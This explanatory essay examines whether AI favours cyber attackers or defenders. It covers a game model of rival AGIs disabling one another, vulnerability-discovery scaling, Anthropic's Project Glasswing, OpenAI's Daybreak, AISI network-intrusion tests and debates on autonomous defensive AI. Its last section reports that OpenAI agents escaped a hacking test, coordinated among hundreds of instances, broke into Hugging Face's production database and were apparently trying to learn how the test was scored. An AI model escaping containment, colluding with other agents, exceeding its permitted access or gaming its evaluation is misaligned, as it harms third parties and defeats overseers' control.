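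If either system can attack or defend, the follower's attack succeeds only if LT + AT is less than DT, which requires the leader to be very slow to defend itself. The follower also risks destruction while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the leader would still prefer to attack, since a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. But this assumes a single round. In a longer contest, a leader that had spent its time on a failed attack might have no defence when its rival struck back.

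An AI system has less reason to attack a rival if it does not know which of them is ahead. Suppose it knows that they are six months apart but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 60, the system can win only if it is ahead, so its chance of success is at most a half. Its rival might also attack while it is still preparing. AI companies already keep some of their best models secret, which could create such doubt, although a capable AI might find out what its rivals have.

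### Many systems, chance and bargaining

With more than two systems, the leader has to beat each rival before that rival's defence is ready, so an attack on all of them must be quick enough to beat the one with the smallest LT + DT. The leader must also divide its resources among its targets. If it had a 92 per cent chance against each of ten rivals and the results were independent, it would beat all ten only about 43 per cent of the time. If all ten shared a flaw, the leader's chance of beating them all might still be 92 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend variety among AGIs as well as numbers, though they grant that variety could make it harder to align them all by the same method. A multipolar outcome could still leave few survivors, since a leader that destroyed nine rivals and failed against the tenth would leave just two systems.

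Part of Bostrom's view of takeoff still holds if chance helps decide who wins. Economists who study conflict often assume that the probability of victory depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources or the difference between them. In the simplest ratio model, a side with twice its rival's resources has a two-thirds chance of winning. Under such a model, a takeoff that widens the gap in capability raises the leader's chance of winning, even if the timing stays the same.

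What each side knows about the other's choice also matters. If the follower could see an attack coming, it would know to defend, and the leader would have to account for that when deciding whether to attack.

Bargaining could prevent the fight. War damages both sides, so they can often do better by agreeing to its likely result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon identified conditions in which this fails, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think AGIs would meet two of them. Each would have secrets and a reason to lie about its strength, and neither could trust the other to keep a promise. A follower that gave up some of its resources in exchange for peace would be easier to attack later.

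A reader of the paper replied that AIs might be able to make agreements they could not break. Several AIs bound this way could act like a single AI pursuing a compromise between their goals. That would prevent a war between them, but it would help people only if the compromise protected human interests.

The same reader expected models to favour the leader more as they became more realistic. Before its one attack is ready, a leader could use its extra time to gather information, acquire more computing power or interfere with its rival's development, and so increase the follower's lag. It might also build up its forces where its rivals could not watch.

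However, the model leaves out defences that exist before the follower does. In the model, the follower starts preparing only when its takeoff ends, so it is exposed during the lag even if its defence time is zero. But engineers and weaker AI systems can secure a data centre years before anyone builds an AGI in it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such a head start and treat it as a shorter defence time, but it could help more than that if the defences were already in place when the leader attacked. They also warn against using the model for a conflict between AI and humanity, which they think would look more like a conventional war.

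### How the balance changes with investment

Whether attacking takes longer than defending depends partly on the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* measures this balance by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is three to one.

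Even then, 6 million would not necessarily overcome 2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that the balance between offense and defense can change as both sides spend more, even if nobody invents a better weapon. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because invaders can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

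Their main example for computers is the search for software flaws. They define a zero-day as a flaw that the software's developers and users do not know about. An attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N that the defender does not know about. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers are:

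| Flaws each side finds | Flaws known only to the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and the defender benefits after that. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of the ones it finds. Later the defender finds so many that few are left for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and also find it in a simple model of invasions. Better AI tools would act like extra effort on both sides, so they could help attackers for a while before helping defenders.

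Passing the turning point does not make the defender safe. When both sides have found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has nine that the defender has missed, as many as when both had found only ten. If one flaw is enough to break in, the defender needs to find nearly all of them. This is harder in larger programs. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker still has 99 usable ones.

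Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also assumes that no new flaws appear, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They report that the basic pattern survives reasonable changes to these assumptions, but in practice defenders would need to find flaws faster than programmers introduced them, and then repair them. Similarity between AI systems is usually a weakness for defenders, but here similar tools on both sides would help them. If both sides used the same AI and it found the same flaws for each, the attacker would have few that the defender didn't know about.

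More investment on both sides eventually favours defence when a full defence at any one point stops an attack there and the defender has the resources to cover every point. These conditions do not always hold, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, two out of ten missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so larger numbers on both sides keep helping the attacker. An AI defender might be able to cover every point in a small program by finding all its flaws, but it could hardly anticipate every lie that might persuade an employee to hand over a password.

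This matters for the Lag-Attack-Defense model, in which a completed defence stops every later attack. If completing a defence requires finding nearly every weakness, it could take far longer than finding one way in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, and if so, the follower loses even without a lag. Defensive work done before either system exists would help most, because the defender could already be past the turning point when the contest began.

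A shift towards defence may not always be an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies can then keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are smaller, quicker and less destructive. Moving from a strong to a moderate offensive advantage could therefore leave both states worse off. This result applies poorly to AGIs that can permanently disable one another, because even a quick war could disable the loser for good.

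### Why the balance might not move far

Some writers doubt that AI will change the balance between attack and defense much, because attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a criminal hacker has to protect stolen money and secure their own computers against the police. A technology that made attacking easier would also make the attackers easier to attack. These writers add that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. War deaths per capita have varied greatly since 1400 but show little long-term trend, despite enormous changes in weapons.

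The record of war deaths is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence. Governments respond to new weapons by changing their tactics and deciding when to fight, so the death rate could stay level even if attacking became much easier or harder. Individual technologies do seem to have affected that balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the common view that machine guns and barbed wire strengthened defence before the First World War, and that European powers failed to foresee the long war of attrition that followed.

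The argument is strongest for companies and governments, which have a lot to lose from retaliation. It is weaker for a lone attacker with little to protect, or for an AI running on thousands of stolen machines that could keep operating after losing most of them. It fails in the case that worries Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein most, where a leader permanently disables every rival at once, because no rival would be left to retaliate.

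## Does giving defenders the strongest AI first make software safer?

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, attackers may benefit first. This doesn't happen when only defenders improve, so a company that builds an unusually good tool for finding flaws could make software safer by letting defenders use it first.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried giving defenders first access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. These included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation,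 and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) attributes its skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model reads the code, looks for places where it might fail, tests them and writes a report with a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model.

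### What changed at the firms with access

Mosk used the launch to measure what early access achieved. His main source is the international system that gives each published flaw an identifier and a public record. He collected all 176,384 records published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 entries found only in China's national database, and matched each flaw to the firms whose products it affected. The records often name whoever found the flaw, and separate catalogues list flaws that attackers have exploited.

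He compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms. The 13 were the twelve launch partners, among them Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Chinese firms made a useful comparison because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined. Mosk followed both groups from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimated this equation:

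log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β·Gᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Nᵢₜ is the number of flaws in firm *i*'s products that became public in month *t*. αᵢ accounts for each firm's usual level, δₜ for whatever affected all firms that month, and εᵢₜ for everything else. Gᵢₜ is 1 for a firm with access from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the number of disclosures grew at firms with access than at the others. Mosk adds 1 to the number of flaws because zero has no logarithm.

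He estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown like those of the Chinese firms. The difference is about 36 flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and those of flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much as those of memory errors, which AI detects most easily because they make a program crash.

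These figures measure the effect of access only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no clear divergence in the months before access, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. Stricter enforcement of China's disclosure rules in 2026 could also have created a false effect, because firms must report flaws to a ministry within two days and may share few details abroad. But known flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them.

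Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, the increase is smaller, at about 40 per cent, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. Oracle, for example, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 a month from June onwards. Stopping in May lowers the estimate, since the effect was still growing in April and May. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that had access from the start.

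The two comparisons also measure different things. The large non-Chinese firms could already use strong, publicly available American models, so the 40 per cent figure is closer to what Mythos Preview added to those models. The 120 per cent figure compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could use no leading American model. When Mosk adjusted separately for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, the effect of Mythos Preview relative to Chinese firms fell to about 63 per cent. That adjustment is probably too large, because it attributes March's increase to Opus 4.6 even though some partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

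The gains were very uneven. Google's monthly count of flaws rose from 70 before the launch to 671 from June onwards, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's stayed at about nine.

The clearest sign that Mythos Preview itself made a difference is that firms with access found many more flaws using their own staff. The average firm published about 4 such flaws a month before the launch and 32 a month afterwards. However, this accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers did not have the model, but they may have been using better public AI tools. The comparison with Chinese firms corrects for these outside reports only if outsiders searched Chinese products just as eagerly.

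Finding more flaws helps little if repairs fall behind. Mosk checked whether they had, using 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' discoveries to software makers. Firms with access took no longer than before to fix them, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The teams that maintain versions of Linux also kept up, with a median of one day between a flaw's publication and its fix.

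Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has yet repaired and published, and there may be many. About 50 organisations found 10,000 flaws, while the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take nearly two years. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different numbers of organisations, but it suggests that repair may now limit progress more than discovery does.

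Many companies pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report, and early access meant these researchers had to compete with Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on code from firms with access reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese firms. They were just as likely as before to report something in a given month, so firms outside the programme seem to have gained some scrutiny. The numbers are small, though. Among researchers who had mostly studied firms with access, the drop amounts to about one flaw per person every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

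### Did attacks fall?

Publishing more flaws could increase attacks, because a disclosure also tells attackers where to look. Mosk therefore measured how many of the published flaws attackers had exploited:

| Outcome at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
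| Exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The last row covers zero-days, which Mosk defines as flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public. Flaws at firms with access became about 70 per cent less likely to be zero-days relative to flaws at Chinese firms, and about 60 per cent less likely relative to flaws at the other large firms.

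These figures do not mean that attacks fell by 60 or 70 per cent. Suppose a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers are already exploiting two of them. If AI helps the firm find 100 more that no attacker knew about, the share of zero-days falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but attackers are still exploiting the same two flaws.

Something like this seems to have happened. Both before and after the launch, the firms with access together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk calls the fall in the share only suggestive, partly because just 13 firms had access. The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak. Evidence of attacks on their products usually appears months after publication, so only eight of their flaws counted as exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the firms with access.

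It may be too early to see a benefit. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days exploited from April to September before the launch, and only about four a month affected the firms with access. These counts are large enough to rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. So far there is good evidence that Glasswing helped firms find and repair more flaws, but no evidence that it reduced attacks.

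The extra disclosures did not cause a wave of attacks either, although they gave attackers more exploit code to use. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the other large firms, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. A widely used forecasting system rated the new flaws about as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, the extra exploit code could become more dangerous once AI lets attackers work through more of it.

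Mosk also cannot see whether users installed the patches. A hospital can remain open to attack for months after a software company fixes a flaw. That delay is more dangerous once the patch is public, because attackers can study it.

### How long the head start lasts

Defenders need to finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. Open-weight models matter most here, because their developers can't withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

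The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested longer attacks, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also warned that the gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance.

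The next model in the series, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos on at least one measure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that its developer, Z.ai, delayed the public release of the model's weights in August by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In later tests by Anthropic, the model produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* gives the totals as 50 and 56 out of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. On that test, the head start had lasted less than five months.

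GPT-6 Astra still did better than GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

The evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap in November. It tested models on two simulated company networks, one of which offered a route into a second company. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which summarised a report in WIRED, GPT-6 Sol met about 81 per cent of goals under OpenAI's restricted programme and DeepSeek's open-weight model met 73 per cent. In the harder test, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall scores are simple averages of the two tests, DeepSeek's model did slightly better in the easier one. Each attempt with DeepSeek's model also cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to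 $46 for OpenAI's. But two networks are a small sample, and American companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

A head start of four or five months is short compared with the time it takes to fix flaws. Before the launch, the makers of Glasswing products fixed only 28 per cent of flaws within 90 days of a report through the Zero Day Initiative. Mosk's averages imply that a fix typically took about 109 days. At that pace, if a flaw were reported on the first day of a five-month head start, users would have about six weeks to install the patch. A flaw reported two months later would probably still be unfixed when attackers got a comparable model.

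Defenders might, however, get a new head start with each model. If their models stay several months ahead of open-weight ones, defenders can repair many of the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find. This works only if repairs keep pace and attackers can't use the restricted models.

### A small group or thousands of defenders

OpenAI chose to give more people access. In February it began a pilot programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and it expanded the programme a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams after checking them. An action plan from the same month argued against limiting advanced models to a few approved organisations. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber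 AI access for vetted defenders*, the plan extended access to federal, state and local government and to smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

Since June, OpenAI's wider cyber programme, Daybreak, has let security companies build OpenAI's restricted models into their products, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. A small business that buys one of these products could benefit without applying for access or employing anyone who knows how to use the model.

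In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including those who review code or respond to break-ins. Daybreak Blue provides general models without the outer filters that block many security requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work, for people who need to write exploits or test a client's defences by attacking them.

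Removing the filters is not enough to give a defender everything the model can do. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent and the Blue version 2 per cent, because the model itself still refused most of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57 per cent, and researchers complained about persistent refusals.

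A larger group of users can protect more software, but it also gives attackers more chances to steal or buy an account. Suppose each account has a one in 10,000 chance of being stolen or sold to an attacker in a year, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance of losing at least one this way is about 0.5 per cent, but with 5,000 it is about 39 per cent. OpenAI tries to lower the risk by checking identities and monitoring use. Since September, it has also required individual users to have physical security keys.

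OpenAI's evidence for Daybreak comes mainly from its own tests and discoveries, including more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. This evidence shows that the models can find important flaws, but not whether thousands of people using them would reduce attacks more than a few large software companies would.

### Firms and countries without access

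Early access leaves everyone else relatively weaker, even if their own security does not get worse. Software makers in China and Russia could not join Glasswing, so companies such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky had to look for flaws with other tools while Apple and Microsoft used Mythos Preview. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company, Anthropic, decided who could have the technology. His estimates suggest that firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to excluded firms. Attackers looking for the easiest target would then have more reason to choose an excluded firm's products.

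Lacking access to the strongest AI is less of a disadvantage for users than for software makers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a Chinese factory that runs it can install the same patch as an American one. But better security at Apple doesn't protect a router made by a company without access.

Insecure routers also endanger people who don't own them. Mosk notes that most of the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which criminals infect and join into large networks. They can use those networks to attack a company anywhere, including one that has Mythos Preview, so Western companies have a reason to want Chinese equipment repaired too.

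Defenders without early access to the strongest AI can use open-weight models, which also shorten the head start of defenders who have it. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. In November another company, A Security, planted 14 flaws in each of several test applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek's model also strayed from its assigned targets more often than the others, which matters to defenders who have permission to test only certain systems.

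Defenders who have to wait for an open-weight model get it at the same time as attackers, so they miss the months in which they could have fixed flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

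## Can defensive AI stop an AI attacker during an attack?

Some attackers will get in however many flaws defenders fix in advance, and defenders then have to stop them before they do serious damage. A defensive AI might notice an intrusion within seconds, matching the speed of an AI attacker. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still thinks attackers have the advantage, because defenders, unlike attackers, can't let their AI act freely.

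Chismon (2026), in *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical while defenders' are all political. An attacker needs to know, for example, whether they can exploit a certain flaw and how to avoid detection. They also find out quickly whether they succeeded. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, quotes Chismon's example of malware that "calls home", meaning it contacts its owner from inside the victim's network. With such clear feedback, an AI can try one thing after another without a person checking each attempt.

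A defender's AI often gets no such feedback. If it blocks a connection and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack or turned away a customer. Its mistakes also do more harm. A failed attack may not hurt the attacker at all, but a defender works on systems that people are using, and a faulty patch can cut off everyone who works from home. Chismon writes that a botched defence that shuts down a company's computers would look much like an attack to some board members, except that they could complain to the defender. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

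The "political" problems are mostly about money, priorities and blame. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) mentions how hard it is to get a budget to replace an old server, or approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. An AI product doesn't solve either problem. A company also has to weigh security against its many other costs, while an attacker can focus entirely on breaking in.

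### When to let an AI act

False alarms make it hard to let a defensive AI act by itself. Suppose an AI checks 100,000 events a day on a company's network, and ten of them are attacks. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 110 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. If the AI only advises people, the false alarms waste some of their time, but if it acts on every alarm, it disrupts legitimate work about 100 times a day.

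Whether a defensive AI should act on an alarm depends on the action. If acting costs *D* in disruption and prevents a loss of *L* when the attack is real, the AI should act when the probability of a real attack is greater than *D/L*. Suppose an attack would cost $1 million, and an alarm has a one in eleven chance of being real, or about 9 per cent. If disconnecting a laptop costs $500, the AI should do it when the probability is above one in 2,000, so the alarm is enough. If stopping a factory costs $400,000, the probability has to be above 40 per cent, so the same alarm is not enough. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in hospitals and industrial plants, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself.

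Chismon recommends a similar approach without the formula. The NCSC has published a framework for judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can reverse it. Organisations would start with the safest tasks, such as having AI summarise threat information for a human analyst.

These tasks are useful, but they don't stop an intruder. To go further, defenders need ways to prove that an action that seems low-risk really is. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives two of Chismon's examples. AI might analyse traffic records to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, or examine a program to establish every network connection it could ever make. A defender who knew this could block all other connections without fear of breaking something. AI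 could do much of this work before an attack, when there is time to check it.

The NCSC still wants to use AI that acts by itself, and in July it announced Cyber Shield, a planned national system in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agents would share information between organisations to detect and contain intruders, but each organisation would control its own agents. The agency admits that the project "faces significant delivery challenges". In the meantime, Chismon advises continuing to improve security in the traditional way.

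### Replies to Chismon

Attackers have constraints too. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that an attacker's AI could scan the wrong target, contact a victim or reveal who is operating it. The attacker might then go to prison, whereas an engineer whose AI breaks a firewall faces discipline or a lawsuit at worst. This is a fair correction, but fear of arrest restrains ordinary criminals much more than government hackers, and it may not restrain an AI outside human control at all.

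Krell thinks organisations should approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance, so that AI can take them immediately. Each system would have a clear owner, and staff would test how to undo each action. A person would still have to approve anything with broad or uncertain effects. His proposal is close to Chismon's, and both treat slow defence as something organisations can partly fix.

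MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes the idea that defenders need AI to keep up. MalwareTech, who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files for ransom, points out that attacks have been automatic for decades. In 2003, a program called SQL Slammer doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. No team of people could have responded in time, with or without a language model, but computers without the flaw it exploited were safe.

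Attacks on a particular company usually take longer, because people still direct much of the work after the break-in. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take, after first getting in, to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so MalwareTech doubts that AI explains the trend.

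A defender has to get from the first alert to containment within that time. Suppose staff take 20 minutes to check an alert, an hour to agree on a response and half an hour to carry it out, 110 minutes in total. An AI that checks the alert instantly reduces this to 90 minutes, which is still far too slow to stop an average attacker. MalwareTech reports that the process can take days, partly because the team that watches for attacks often has no authority to lock an account or disconnect a machine. Many companies also get so many false alarms that real alerts wait in a queue.

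His argument is strongest against products that speed up only the first step. It is weaker against AI that could also contain an intruder, though such AI again raises Chismon's problem of what an AI may safely do. The two agree on more than the title *Machine Speed is a lie* suggests. MalwareTech says some alerts, including those for the theft of stored passwords, almost never have an innocent cause. An organisation could set a simple rule in advance, without generative AI, to lock the affected account whenever such an alert appears.

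MalwareTech also wrote that attacks automated with AI were still extremely rare. On 2 September, however, the security company Palo Alto Networks described a case in which a person used frontier AI to breach a company's network autonomously in under ten hours. It estimated that several human attackers would have needed about two weeks. Palo Alto sells defences against AI attacks, and one case doesn't show that such attacks are common. Later that month, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of patches software makers were issuing.

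### The Zero Energy test

Stronger evidence of what AI attackers can do came in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a way through for the model to find, and it added protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic security software on individual machines.

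Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* explains that the models had access to the network but no passwords for it. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research section, and they had to work out the rest:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
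| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI was struck by how the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools to get through. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier networks.

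The cost of such an attack also seems to have fallen quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network, which had a planted attack route and no real defences, in 3 of 10 attempts. MalwareTech estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and reasoned that a criminal could hire several people for that much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about a fiftieth of the lower estimate, on a network AISI considers significantly harder.

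But the network had no security team, only automatic security software, and neither a person nor an AI responded to the intrusion. The test therefore measured whether a model could find a way through a well-built network with as much time as it needed and nobody trying to remove it. It did not measure whether the model could stay hidden, keep its access after someone noticed it, or finish before someone stopped it.

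An attacker loses some of their usual advantage after getting in, because they have to avoid a successful response at every step, while a defender may need to notice only one. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is about 64 per cent. The defenders' advantages listed in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* include the ability to observe their own networks and the fact that attacks take time. In Zero Energy, no defender was there to use either advantage.

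Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in a post accompanying the results that the test did not provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that he expected such attacks to be detectable, but said detection would help only if defenders reacted in time.

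The times in the test give a rough idea of how quickly defenders would need to act. A team on duty day and night would have had about 15 hours to stop a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and more than five hours to stop the fastest. A company whose staff are away from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday leaves its network unattended for 62 hours, which is longer than the median time for either model. An attacker trying to avoid detection might need more time than the models, which had no reason to hide their activity.

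Other features of the test made the attack easier in some ways and harder in others. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' password protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was smaller than most real ones, with no cloud services or employees, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra should not get the same results.

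However, the models had no internet access and no help from people, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027. AISI plans to test models that start outside the network separately from those that start inside. A test with an active security team would give better evidence of whether defenders could stop the models.

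### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face and reached its production database, which holds data for the live service. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were meant to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which raises doubts about relying on groups of AI guards. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's test was scored.

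According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

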